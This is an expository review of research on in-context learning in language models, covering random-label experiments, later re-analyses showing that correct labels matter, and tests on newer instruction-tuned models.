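Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, gave the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-14B a one-sentence rule, which is much less evidence than fifty contrary answers. For example, one rule was that the word "letter" should be interpreted as "mouse". They then measured how probable each word was as the ending of an unfinished sentence, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". With 30 words they could form 870 such rules.

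On average, the rule raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. Goworek and Dubossarsky then put another sentence between the rule and the unfinished sentence, without saying what it was for. These are the four combinations, with their example words.

| Rule | Sentence added | Word the rule favors | Effect of the sentence |
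|---|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | letter | almost none |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | letter | preference switches to "mouse" |
| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | mouse | preference switches to "letter" |
| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | mouse | preference for "mouse" weakens |

(For the last two rules, the unfinished sentence is about mailing something in an envelope.) Without a rule, the added sentences had very little effect. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model treats the rule as evidence, which later usage can revise. They compare this to conversation. If someone says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left, the listener reconsiders what the speaker wants to drink.

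The comparison is fair within limits, but a person wouldn't necessarily respond to these prompts as the model did. A rule that "letter" means mouse doesn't change the meaning of "mouse", so ending the sentence about the cat with "mouse" doesn't break the rule, with or without the added sentence. In the third combination, the rule is that "mouse" means letter, and the added sentence uses "letter" for an animal that eats crumbs. A person could easily conclude that the two words had swapped meanings and would then write that someone mailed the "mouse", but the model moved towards "letter".

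Word repetition would be a simpler explanation for much of the table, since in all four rows the model ended up preferring whichever word the added sentence had just used. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that models tend to repeat words from earlier in the prompt, and that their results can't separate this tendency from reinterpretation of the rule. Repetition alone doesn't explain why the added sentences mattered so little without a rule, or why "mouse" became less probable in the last row. They tested only one model, and they measured which word it would write, although the rule was about how to read a word. The experiment is therefore better evidence that later text can weaken an instruction than of how the model understood the instruction or the later text.

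### Pointing out the conflict

In several of these cases, the most reasonable response would be to ask which instruction the user meant, or at least to mention the conflict. Models rarely do this. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions. A search for key phrases found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one 72–95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, models followed the earlier one only 23–63% of the time.

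*ConInstruct* (2025) describes a prompt that told models to acknowledge conflicts between instructions and ask for clarification. The models did so, but they also asked for clarification when the instructions didn't conflict.

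## Min and colleagues' test of random labels

In 2022, Min and colleagues tested whether language models depend on correct labels in demonstrations by replacing them with random ones. Most models did almost as well as before, even though the labels no longer reliably showed what the right answers looked like.

### The models and the datasets

Min and colleagues used six language models released between 2019 and 2021. The smallest were GPT-2 Large and MetaICL, with 774 million parameters each. MetaICL is GPT-2 Large trained further on prompts with demonstrations. The others were GPT-J (6 billion parameters), two fairseq models (6.7 and 13 billion) and the base version of GPT-3 (175 billion). All six are far weaker than current models, and none had instruction tuning.

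Min and colleagues used 26 datasets. Sixteen were for classification, including sentiment, paraphrase, NLI and hate speech, and ten were for multiple-choice questions or sentence completion. For each dataset, they made five random draws of 16 demonstrations from the training data. To save money, they ran GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model on only six datasets, with three draws each, so there is less evidence about the two largest models than about the others.

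The standard prompts contained no instruction. A demonstration was just an input followed by its label, such as the question "What creates a valley?" and then "water". The experimenters compared the model's scores for four options, but the prompt didn't list the other three (feet, rock and sand). The model could therefore infer the task only from the demonstrations and the new input.

Min and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice tasks and macro-F1 on classification tasks. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, however rare it is. If 90% of the posts in a hate speech dataset are harmless, a model that calls every post harmless has 90% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 47%, because its F1 score is about 95% on the harmless label and 0% on the hateful one.

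### Direct and channel scoring

The paper's abstract mentions 12 models because Min and colleagues counted each of the six models twice, once with each of two scoring methods. Direct scoring, the usual method, picks the label with the highest P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x).

Channel scoring reverses the order. Each label comes before its input, and the experimenter measures how probable the new input is after each possible label:

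ŷ = the label y in C with the highest P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y).

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, derived this method from Bayes' rule:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x).

P(x) is the same for every label, so it can't affect which label scores highest. If all labels are equally likely in advance, P(y) drops out too, and only P(x | y) remains. In their example, the input is the review "A three-hour cinema master class" and the two labels are "It was great" and "It was terrible". With direct scoring, the model reads the review and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the two labels. With channel scoring, the model reads each label separately and the experimenter measures the probability of the review after each one.

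The two methods can give very different answers because a language model's probabilities are imperfect. Suppose a model assigns "positive" twice the probability of "negative" after almost any review, perhaps because most of the demonstrations ended in "positive". Direct scoring would then label almost every review positive. Channel scoring doesn't require the model to predict a label, so this bias matters much less.

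In the 2021 tests on eleven classification datasets, demonstrations lowered GPT-2 Large's average accuracy from 43.5% to 38.5% with direct scoring but raised it from 52.0% to 58.9% with channel scoring. On a two-label film review task, the model scored 59% with direct scoring and 85% with channel scoring.

Channel scoring is further from ordinary use, though, because someone who asks a model to classify a review reads the label it produces and doesn't compare how well two labels predict the review.

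### Random labels in place of correct ones

Min and colleagues compared prompts with correct demonstrations, prompts with random labels and prompts with no demonstrations. They drew each random label from the label space with equal probability, or, for multiple choice, from the options for that question. Switching from correct to random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, depending on the model. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

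Whether these losses are small depends on how much the demonstrations had helped. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tested two of the models on the same 26 datasets in *MetaICL*. These are the averages, in per cent.

| Model and scoring | No demonstrations | 16 correct demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, direct | 34.8 | 38.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 Large, channel | 36.5 | 43.1 | 6.6 |
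| GPT-J, direct | 31.5 | 43.8 | 12.3 |
| GPT-J, channel | 39.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 |

With random labels, GPT-J lost 5.0 points in classification with channel scoring. That loss is small compared with its total score but large compared with the 8.9 points it gained from demonstrations across all 26 datasets. The finding that random labels do little harm is more convincing for models that lost only a point or two.

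Besides breaking the pairing of inputs and labels, random labels misrepresent how common each label is, which may explain some of the loss. If 90% of posts are harmless, about 14 of 16 correct demonstrations will have the harmless label, but only about 8 will if the experimenter picks labels with equal probability. When Min and colleagues drew random labels in their true proportions instead, GPT-J's loss fell from 5.0 to 3.5 points, and MetaICL's from 1.9 to 1.3.

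However, this change also makes more of the labels correct. In the example, labels drawn with equal probability are right half the time, while labels drawn in a 90:10 ratio are right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The comparison therefore can't show whether the smaller losses come from the more realistic label proportions or from the extra correct labels.

### Models that were close to guessing

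A model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose when its demonstrations get worse. In a footnote, Min and colleagues concede that with direct scoring, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model were not significantly better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets. They also report that the larger fairseq model, with channel scoring, did significantly better in classification with no demonstrations than with correct ones. They therefore give these four results less weight in the rest of the paper.

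In the *MetaICL* paper, random guessing had a macro-F1 of 36.0% on 20 classification datasets, 12 of which are among the 16 in the random-label experiment. GPT-2 Large with correct demonstrations and direct scoring reached 37.4%, so it would have been hard for random labels to lower that score by much.

Under direct scoring, GPT-J reached 43.6% on the same 20 datasets with demonstrations and 31.5% without them. More than 4 points of this 12-point gain only brought it up to the level of guessing. A model can score below that level by giving nearly every input the same label, which lowers macro-F1. Demonstrations could correct this just by showing that several labels are in use, whether or not those labels are paired with the right inputs.

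Excluding the three near-chance models, the classification evidence from direct scoring comes from MetaICL on all 16 datasets, and from GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model on three datasets each. Most of the good evidence about classification therefore depends on channel scoring. The multiple-choice results are less affected, because the footnote's exceptions all concern classification.

### Prompts with every label wrong

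To find out whether the models relied on the random labels that happened to be correct, Min and colleagues varied the number of correct labels from all 16 to none. They did this with MetaICL and GPT-J on five classification and four multiple-choice datasets, using channel scoring for classification and direct scoring for multiple choice. They report how much of the benefit of demonstrations was left:

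share of gain kept = (score with wrong labels − score with no demonstrations) / (score with correct labels − score with no demonstrations).

For example, if a model scores 40% without demonstrations, 50% with correctly labeled ones and 48% with wrongly labeled ones, it keeps 80% of the gain despite the wrong labels.

When every demonstration label was wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification, where it still did significantly better than with no demonstrations.

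When a task has only two labels, making every label wrong flips them. Three of the five classification datasets have two labels (one each for paraphrase, NLI and hate speech), so using all wrong labels on them was a conflict test. MetaICL's small drop in performance is therefore good evidence that it didn't follow the mapping at all closely.

GPT-J's drop in performance suggests that it didn't ignore the labels completely, because a model that did would have lost nothing. The drop was also about twice the 5 points it lost with random labels, about half of which are wrong in a two-label task. The two figures come from different sets of datasets, so the match may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if each wrong label did a little harm.

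The multiple-choice results show that the right answers weren't needed for the gain, but they are less informative about whether a model will follow a false rule. Wrong answers to unrelated questions, such as "feet" for what creates a valley, don't teach a different way of answering unless the model infers that it should always choose a wrong option.

Min and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. Even 4 demonstrations helped significantly. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points, except in classification with 4 demonstrations, where scores fell by 4.4 points. Scores hardly rose beyond 8 demonstrations, even with correct labels, whereas ordinary training usually benefits much more from extra labelled data. Min and colleagues suggest that labelled data is mainly useful for learning the mapping from inputs to labels, and that a model can pick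 up everything else from a few examples.

Limits on prompt length may explain at least some of this plateau. *MetaICL* also reports that scores levelled off near 16 demonstrations, and attributes this to longer prompts not fitting into the model.

Random labels lowered scores only slightly with both standard and more natural templates, and the natural ones didn't always give better scores. For an NLI pair about a girl found in Drummondville, the standard template gave the two sentences and the label "entailment", while the natural one asked "True or False?" and used those words as labels.

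### What the demonstrations contributed

Min and colleagues then looked for the features of the demonstrations, other than correct labels, that were responsible for most of the gain. They removed one feature at a time, using MetaICL and GPT-J on the same nine datasets. The table shows how they altered a demonstration from a dataset about the sentiment of financial news.

| Version | Input | Label |
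|---|---|---|
| Correct | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | neutral |
| Random label | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | negative |
| Text from another source | Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition. | neutral |
| Random English word as label | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | wave |
| No label | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | |
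| Label only | | neutral |

To test the effect of the input text, Min and colleagues replaced it with random sentences of matching length from a collection of web news and kept the random labels. Scores fell another 3 to 16 points compared with random labels on the original inputs, except for MetaICL with direct scoring, which was hardly affected. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J with direct scoring did worse with the unrelated sentences than with no demonstrations at all. They think inputs of the right kind help by making the task more like ordinary text prediction, where a passage usually resembles what came before it.

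This part of the result may not hold for newer models that also receive an instruction. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave instruction-tuned models 32 film review demonstrations and replaced some or all of the reviews with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east. Accuracy fell only slightly, and hardly at all for Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models. Every demonstration came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis, so the models could identify the task without film reviews.

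The kind of input could still matter a great deal in the same experiment. Qiu and colleagues edited reviews to reverse their meaning, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence that calls a film wonderful, and corrected the labels to match. When all 32 demonstrations were edited this way, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. Llama may have picked up the repeated pairing of "wonderful" with "negative" and applied it to reviews without the "can't". If so, the demonstrations lowered its accuracy because it did use the link between inputs and labels.

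In another test, Min and colleagues replaced the labels with random English words, paired at random with the original inputs. The model still had to choose among the real labels for the new input, but the demonstrations no longer showed what those labels were. With direct scoring, this lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the real set. With channel scoring, the drop was 0 to 2 points, and scores sometimes rose. The difference makes sense because direct scoring depends on the probability the model assigns to the label words, which increases when they appear as labels in the demonstrations, while channel scoring only requires the model to predict the input.

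This explains the losses in classification better than those in multiple choice, where each question has its own options, so the demonstrations can't list the possible answers to the next question. Min and colleagues suggest that the options in a dataset still have something in common. In OpenBookQA, for instance, many answers are names of objects such as "bolts" or "screws", and the demonstrations can reveal this.

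Pairing each input with something in the label's position also mattered. When the prompt contained only inputs or only labels, models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. But when the pairs were kept, MetaICL with direct scoring retained 95% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and 82% in multiple choice, even though the inputs were random news sentences and the labels were drawn at random from the right set. For example, a notice about a lithograph, paired with the label "neutral", was nearly as useful as a correct example from the financial news.

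With channel scoring, the inputs mattered, but the models kept most of their gain from the demonstrations when the labels were random words. MetaICL kept 82% of its gain in classification and 86% in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 87% and 75%.

However, "format" covers more than having two parts. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every demonstration repeated the new input, each time with a random label. These prompts had the right kind of text, the right set of labels and the usual pairing, yet they did significantly worse than most of the other versions with demonstrations. Min and colleagues suspect that text repeated 16 times looks like part of the separator between examples. The demonstrations also contradict each other, since the same text appears with several labels.

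### Why MetaICL was the least sensitive to labels

Random labels affected MetaICL the least, even though its developers trained it specifically to learn from demonstrations. Min and colleagues report that random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, although their appendix gives a drop of 1.9 points for classification with channel scoring. Even the larger drop is well below GPT-J's 5.0 points.

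The training worked as follows. At each step, Min and colleagues picked one of 61 tasks, drew 17 examples from it and put them in a single prompt. They then adjusted the model's weights to raise the probability of the last label given everything before it:

P(y₁₇ | x₁, y₁, …, x₁₆, y₁₆, x₁₇).

The 26 test datasets were not among these tasks. *MetaICL* describes the training as teaching a model to recover the meaning of a task from its examples. The random-label experiment, done a year later with the same lead author, suggests that the model mostly learned something simpler.

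Min and colleagues suggest that this kind of training encourages a model to rely on whatever is easiest to use. The format and the set of texts the model has to predict (labels in direct scoring, inputs in channel scoring) are easier to pick up than the mapping from inputs to labels. This fits the ablations, where the direct version of MetaICL did almost as well without relevant inputs and the channel version did almost as well without real labels.

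The labels used in training were ordinary words such as "positive" and "entailment", which often reveal what they stand for. A model could usually get the answer right by recognising the task from these words and judging the last input on its own, so training gave little reward for comparing the inputs and labels of the first 16 examples.

An experiment in the appendix of the *MetaICL* paper supports this explanation. Min and colleagues replaced each label with a random English word, for example "apple" for entailment and "orange" for no entailment. Unlike in the later ablation, each word consistently stood for one label, and the model had to answer with these words, so it could do the task only by using the mapping. MetaICL's macro-F1 with direct scoring fell from 43.4% to 30.1%, below the 36.0% expected from guessing.

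They then trained a new version with random words as labels, reassigning the words at every step so that they provided no information about the answer. This version scored 43.5% with random words and 40.7% with the original labels. A model trained the same way but without demonstrations scored only 23.1% with random words, since nothing in its prompts explained them. The improvement must therefore have come from using the demonstrations' mapping.

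The retrained model was still only 7.5 points better than guessing, and Min and colleagues call the overall performance relatively poor. But it had only 774 million parameters. Even at that size, a model's use of the mapping depended partly on whether its training had required it.

### What follows from the result

The experiments show that demonstrations can help a model even if it doesn't use their input-label mapping. MetaICL keeps nearly all of its gain when every label is wrong, so the gain can't come from the labels being correct. Min and colleagues point out that someone with unlabelled texts and a list of possible labels can therefore pair them at random and get much of the benefit of real demonstrations.

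These results don't show that models can't use the mapping. The retrained MetaICL did use it, and GPT-J did worse at classification when all the labels were wrong. Random labels are also a poor test of this ability because they offer no rule to learn.

Min and colleagues are mostly careful about this distinction. They write that a model "may ignore the task defined by the demonstrations" and rely on what it learned in training. They say that whether models learn at test time depends on the definition of learning. They take their findings to suggest that models don't learn new tasks from demonstrations if learning a task means picking up its input-label mapping, but that models do learn if the definition includes adapting to the kind of input, the labels and the format.

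The negative half of that answer goes further than the evidence. The datasets were established benchmarks for tasks such as sentiment and NLI, which the models could have met in their training text. Testing whether a model can learn a new task from demonstrations requires a mapping it doesn't already know. Min and colleagues accept that models may make more use of correct labels in artificial tasks. They also accept that their averages hide differences between datasets, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on financial news. These differences became a central point in later criticism.

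If a model does rely on what it already knows, it may do poorly on unusual tasks. In a reply to reviewers, Min and colleagues warned that in-context learning could be risky for problems unlike those in the training data, and suggested that practitioners might instead collect labelled data and train the model on it. A Stanford AI Lab post builds on the same experiments to explain in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, one of several competing explanations.

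Min and colleagues also propose that instructions, like demonstrations, prompt a model to use an ability it already has. They didn't test this, and none of their prompts combined random labels with an instruction. They cite Webson and Pavlick as partial support, though that paper's zero-shot results with T0++ were less favourable to the idea.

The demonstrations in these experiments were random examples from each dataset, and most had little in common with the new input beyond the task. Many applications instead search for the examples most similar to the input, whose labels carry more information. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on news reports and party manifestos in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* On the two tasks where similar examples helped substantially, they obtained 74–93% of the improvement without a language model, by giving each text the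 most common label among its nearest examples. When they kept the examples but changed the labels, for instance by swapping "protest" and "rally", the language models' predictions changed too.

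## Re-analyses that found that correct labels matter

Average accuracy over many datasets can stay almost level even if accuracy on a few of them changes a lot. Later in 2022, Kang Min Yoo and colleagues responded to the random-label result in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* by looking at datasets one at a time, using 17 classification datasets and mainly two base models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters). In their most striking example, a hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 percentage points between prompts with all labels correct and prompts with all labels wrong, according to their introduction.

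### Two measures of the effect of labels

Yoo and colleagues objected that earlier work had left readers to judge by eye whether a drop was small. They proposed two measures. The first, sensitivity, comes from testing a model with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the demonstration labels correct, and fitting a straight line to its accuracy:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels).

Sensitivity is the slope, β₁. If it is 0.3, accuracy falls by 0.3 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels, or by 30 points if all the labels are wrong instead of correct.

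The second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, compares the loss from random labels with the gain from correctly labelled demonstrations:

ratio = (correct labels − random labels) / (correct labels − no demonstrations).

Suppose a model scores 50% with no demonstrations, 80% with correct labels and 74% with random ones. Random labels lose 6 of the 30 points gained with correct labels, so the ratio is 0.2 and the model keeps four-fifths of its gain. If the scores are instead 50%, 90% and 60%, random labels lose 30 of the 40 points, so the ratio is 0.75 and most of the gain depends on correct labels.

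With direct scoring, the average sensitivity was 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 31 points on average when every label was wrong. Sensitivity on individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 (hate speech).

### Label frequency and the hate speech result

These are some of GPT-J's accuracies from the appendix, in per cent. Shuffled labels are the 16 demonstrations' correct labels in a random order, so each label appears the same number of times as before.

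| Dataset | No demonstrations | Correct | Shuffled | Random | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89.5 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 64.0 | 14.0 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 75.5 | 90.3 | 64.0 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| Financial news | 29.6 | 71.0 | 44.8 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| TREC (types of question) | 21.6 | 49.2 | 30.4 | 28.1 | 17.9 |
| RTE (NLI) | 52.7 | 53.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 | 44.6 |
| Medical question pairs | 49.5 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 44.9 |

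The hate speech gap is 66.5 points here, not 80, and it is weak evidence that GPT-J used the input-label mapping. With no demonstrations, the model had an accuracy of 89.5% and a macro-F1 of 47.2%, the scores it would get by calling every post harmless. Correct demonstrations lowered its accuracy, and shuffling their labels restored most of the lost accuracy. Most of the demonstrations are harmless posts, so making every label wrong labels nearly all of them hateful. If GPT-J had chosen the label it saw most often, it would have scored about 90% with correct labels and 10% with wrong ones.

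The ratio is misleading for this dataset. Correct demonstrations did worse than no demonstrations, which makes the ratio negative, and Yoo and colleagues set negative values to 0. The dataset with the highest sensitivity would therefore count as one where labels had no effect.

The film reviews are a better example, because the two labels are about equally common. With random labels, GPT-J's score fell 37 points, to well below its score with no demonstrations. Shuffling alone lowered scores by 26 points on financial news and 19 points on TREC.

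Much of the overall effect seems to come from label frequency, which shuffling the labels preserves. Averaging the appendix's scores for GPT-J over 16 datasets gives 62.2% with correct labels, 56.7% with shuffled ones and 43.5% with random ones. This average leaves out the seventeenth dataset, which has the same figures as the medical questions, apparently by mistake. Random labels lower the average by about 19 points, and shuffled ones by less than 6. The drop from shuffling may understate the effect of the mapping between inputs and labels, since shuffling leaves many labels correct when one label is very common. Still, it is close to the largest average loss that Min and colleagues reported, so the two papers disagree less about the average than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over whether the average is a good guide to any one dataset.

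Yoo and colleagues suspected that label frequency was raising their sensitivity scores, so they tested four datasets with very uneven labels, using demonstrations in which each label was equally common. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX. Swapping every label in a balanced two-label set leaves both labels equally common, so the remaining sensitivity is much better evidence than the original hate speech result that the mapping between inputs and labels matters.

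### Tasks that the models could barely do

RTE and the medical questions show why some datasets seem insensitive to labels. With correct labels, GPT-J scored 53.7% on RTE, only one point above the 52.7% it would get by always giving the more common answer, so random labels could hardly lower its score.

To check whether this was a general pattern, Yoo and colleagues compared each dataset's sensitivity with how far the model's accuracy, given correct labels, exceeded a random baseline. Sensitivity rose with the margin over the baseline. Where sensitivity was below 0.1, the models mostly struggled to classify the texts.

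Every dataset of this kind lowers the average and makes labels look less important, so Yoo and colleagues warn against using sensitivity without also reporting accuracy.

### Scoring, calibration, prompts and size

The effect of labels also depended on choices that have little to do with the task, such as the scoring method. Channel scoring was less sensitive to the labels than direct scoring, with similar accuracy. Most of the good evidence about classification in the original experiment came from channel scoring, so that evidence may apply less well to direct scoring.

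In one paper, which used direct scoring, GPT-J's performance on SST-2 fell from 90.3% to 53.6% when random labels replaced correct ones. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) used channel scoring with the same model and dataset, and performance fell only from 88.8% to 86.1%. Both experiments used 16 demonstrations and five random draws, but other details of the prompts may have differed.

The choice of model could matter just as much. With direct scoring on SST-2, GPT-NeoX did about as well as GPT-J with correct labels (88.3%) but lost only 3 points with random ones.

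Yoo and colleagues also tried calibration, which corrects for a model's general preference for some label words over others. It reduced sensitivity to label correctness and usually improved accuracy. The lower sensitivity would be expected if models prefer whichever label is common in the demonstrations. Random labels change how common each label is, and calibration would remove some of the harm caused by that change.

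More detailed prompts also reduced sensitivity without lowering accuracy. The shortest template gave only the review and its label, while the most detailed one included the question "Is the following review positive or negative?" Such an instruction states the task, so the model depends less on the demonstrations to identify it. Min and colleagues used minimal templates for most of their tests, which should have made labels matter more, so helpful wording can't explain their small losses.

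Increasing the number of demonstrations from 1 to 16 had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose, and so did the harm from wrong labels.

Yoo and colleagues compared five models ranging from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). Sensitivity to label correctness rose with size up to GPT-J's 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, although accuracy with correct labels kept improving. They had thought that larger models might be less sensitive because they have more knowledge to rely on. The comparison covered only six datasets, and they ran GPT-3 once.

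### Measuring the model's confidence

Accuracy can hide an effect of labels even within a single dataset. Suppose that in a two-label task, a model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 after demonstrations with correct labels and 0.55 after demonstrations with random labels. It answers correctly both times, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its confidence is much lower with random labels.

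Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. In this example it falls from −0.05 to −0.60. They tested LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine classification tasks. They drew random labels from those in the training data, so each label stayed about as common as it really is. This avoids the main problem with the hate speech result.

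They also measured the effect at every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. This took no extra computation, because a single pass through a long prompt gives a result for each number. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so its prediction for the label of the tenth demonstration is a test with nine demonstrations.

When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered its log likelihood significantly, and the gap grew as the prompt got longer. For the largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, the drop on film reviews was 0.51, which means the right answer was typically about 1.7 times as probable with correct labels as with random ones. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, the drop was only 0.04.

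The smaller models' results fit the pattern of task difficulty. On RTE, random labels lowered LLaMa-2-7B's score by only 0.03, but the smaller models struggled to beat guessing on tasks that compare two texts. The score of the 70-billion-parameter version, which was good enough at the task to use the labels, fell by 0.22.

Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect: the earlier study didn't measure probabilities, normally used at most 16 demonstrations, included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and had some scores close to chance. The second and third reasons suggest that the original result should become less typical as models get larger and prompts get longer.

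The first reason needs more care because lower confidence does not always harm users. On film reviews, only one of the four Falcon models, the 40-billion-parameter base version, lost much accuracy with random labels. Someone who reads only the top answer would have noticed little difference with the other three. Lower confidence is also appropriate here, since random labels are evidence that the right label is hard to predict. The log likelihoods refute the claim that models ignore the mapping, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that users can often do without correct labels. The accuracy results for the LLaMa models are stronger evidence against that second claim, because accuracy fell more often and sometimes came close to the level of guessing.

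### A task that was not in the training data

To make sure that a model wasn't just recognising a familiar task, Kossen and colleagues made a new dataset from private messages that two of them had sent each other. The model had to predict who wrote each message. After removing items such as web links and missed-call notices, they had 58 messages from one author and 51 from the other. The messages included "Would 10.30am on Tuesday work?" and "The vacation is 16 days!"

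A model may know from its training what it means to identify an author, but it can't know how these two people write to each other. Always choosing the more frequent author would give about 53% accuracy. Every model except the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B did better than guessing. Among the LLaMa-2 models, accuracy rose with size and with the number of demonstrations.

This is the clearest evidence that models can learn a new input-label mapping from demonstrations. It is limited because the experiment used one small dataset and the mapping may be simple. A few favourite words or subjects could be enough to tell the authors apart, but the model would still have to learn from the labels which author used them.

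### The lasting pull of the semantic prior

Models can use the mapping without relying on it completely. Kossen and colleagues also flipped the labels so that the demonstrations contradicted the semantic prior. The larger models learned to give the flipped answers more often than chance, but they remained less certain of them than of the usual answers, and adding more demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap.

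They measured certainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. On film reviews, where the maximum entropy is 0.69, LLaMa-2-70B's entropy was 0.17 higher with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. News has four topics, so the experimenters rotated the labels instead of swapping them, calling world news "sports" and sports "business". This raised entropy by 1.00, out of a maximum of 1.39.

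Some instructions helped the model give the flipped answers, but only when there were few demonstrations. One instruction stated that "negative means positive and positive means negative", and another told the model to ignore all prior knowledge. With many demonstrations, performance levelled off at about the same point with or without an instruction.

Kossen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations cannot fully overcome a preference learned in training. Their curves end where the models' context windows are full, so the conclusion depends on the curves having flattened by then. They also tested only models from 2023, none of which had been trained on human feedback.

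### Labels near the query count for more

The order of the demonstrations matters too. In another test, Kossen and colleagues changed the mapping partway through the prompt. For example, one prompt might have 20 film reviews with ordinary labels followed by 20 with flipped labels, a second might put the flipped labels first, and a third might alternate between them. All three contain equal evidence for each mapping, so a learner that weighted every demonstration equally would label the next review the same way after each prompt.

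In nearly all the combinations of task and model tested, the models' predictions leaned towards whichever label mapping came last in the prompt. Random labels may therefore reduce accuracy by more or less depending on where the wrong ones appear, and an average over many prompts would not show this variation.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a much more extreme case with base models. Seven demonstrations had the wrong label for the test item, and one had the right label. Accuracy was 100% when the demonstration with the right label came immediately before the test item and 0% when it came first in the prompt.

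### Demonstrations that resemble the query

Min and colleagues had picked their demonstrations at random. Soon afterwards, two of the same researchers, Xinxi Lyu and Sewon Min, worked with others to compare random demonstrations with the nearest neighbours of each test input, using GPT-J and three datasets of customer reviews. Correct and random labels again gave similar scores when the demonstrations were random, but random labels gave significantly lower scores than correct ones when the demonstrations were nearest neighbours.

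In one of their examples, the model has to judge the review "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price." The prompt includes a very similar review, "This player is not worth any price." The model answers "terrible" if that review is labeled "terrible" and "great" if it is labeled "great".

They then included a demonstration with the same input as the test example. When its label was wrong, GPT-J gave that wrong label 73.9% of the time and GPT-NeoX 81.7%. GPT-J normally classified about 84% of these reviews correctly, so it would have given the wrong label only about 16% of the time if it had ignored the demonstration's label. Channel scoring, which usually makes labels matter less, didn't prevent the models from copying the wrong label.

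Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, also gave models the training examples most similar to each test input. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores dropped significantly on almost every dataset. One exception was RTE, where random labels didn't lower scores, as would be expected if their models, like GPT-J, could barely do the task. They didn't compare correct and random labels on randomly chosen demonstrations, so their experiment alone can't show that similarity made the labels matter more.

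Similar demonstrations are also the most useful kind. In the same study, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 did better at classification, on average, with similar demonstrations than GPT-NeoX, a model about 160 times larger, did with random ones. Wrong labels therefore do the most harm to people who pick similar demonstrations to get better results.

### Results from newer models

Few studies have repeated the random-label test on models from 2025 or 2026, but several have run similar tests. Qiu and colleagues varied the share of correct labels for instruction-tuned models. These are some of the models' accuracies, in per cent.

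| Model | No demonstrations | None correct | Half correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 79.0 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.8 | 80.8 | 91.9 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 90.5 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 26.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 74.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

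Qwen3.5-9B lost 48 points when every label was wrong, while the 27-billion-parameter version lost 3 and still did better than with no demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones. The smallest Qwen3.5 model got worse as more of the labels became correct, which neither side of the debate would predict. These effects follow no simple trend with model size or release date, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's, even within a family.

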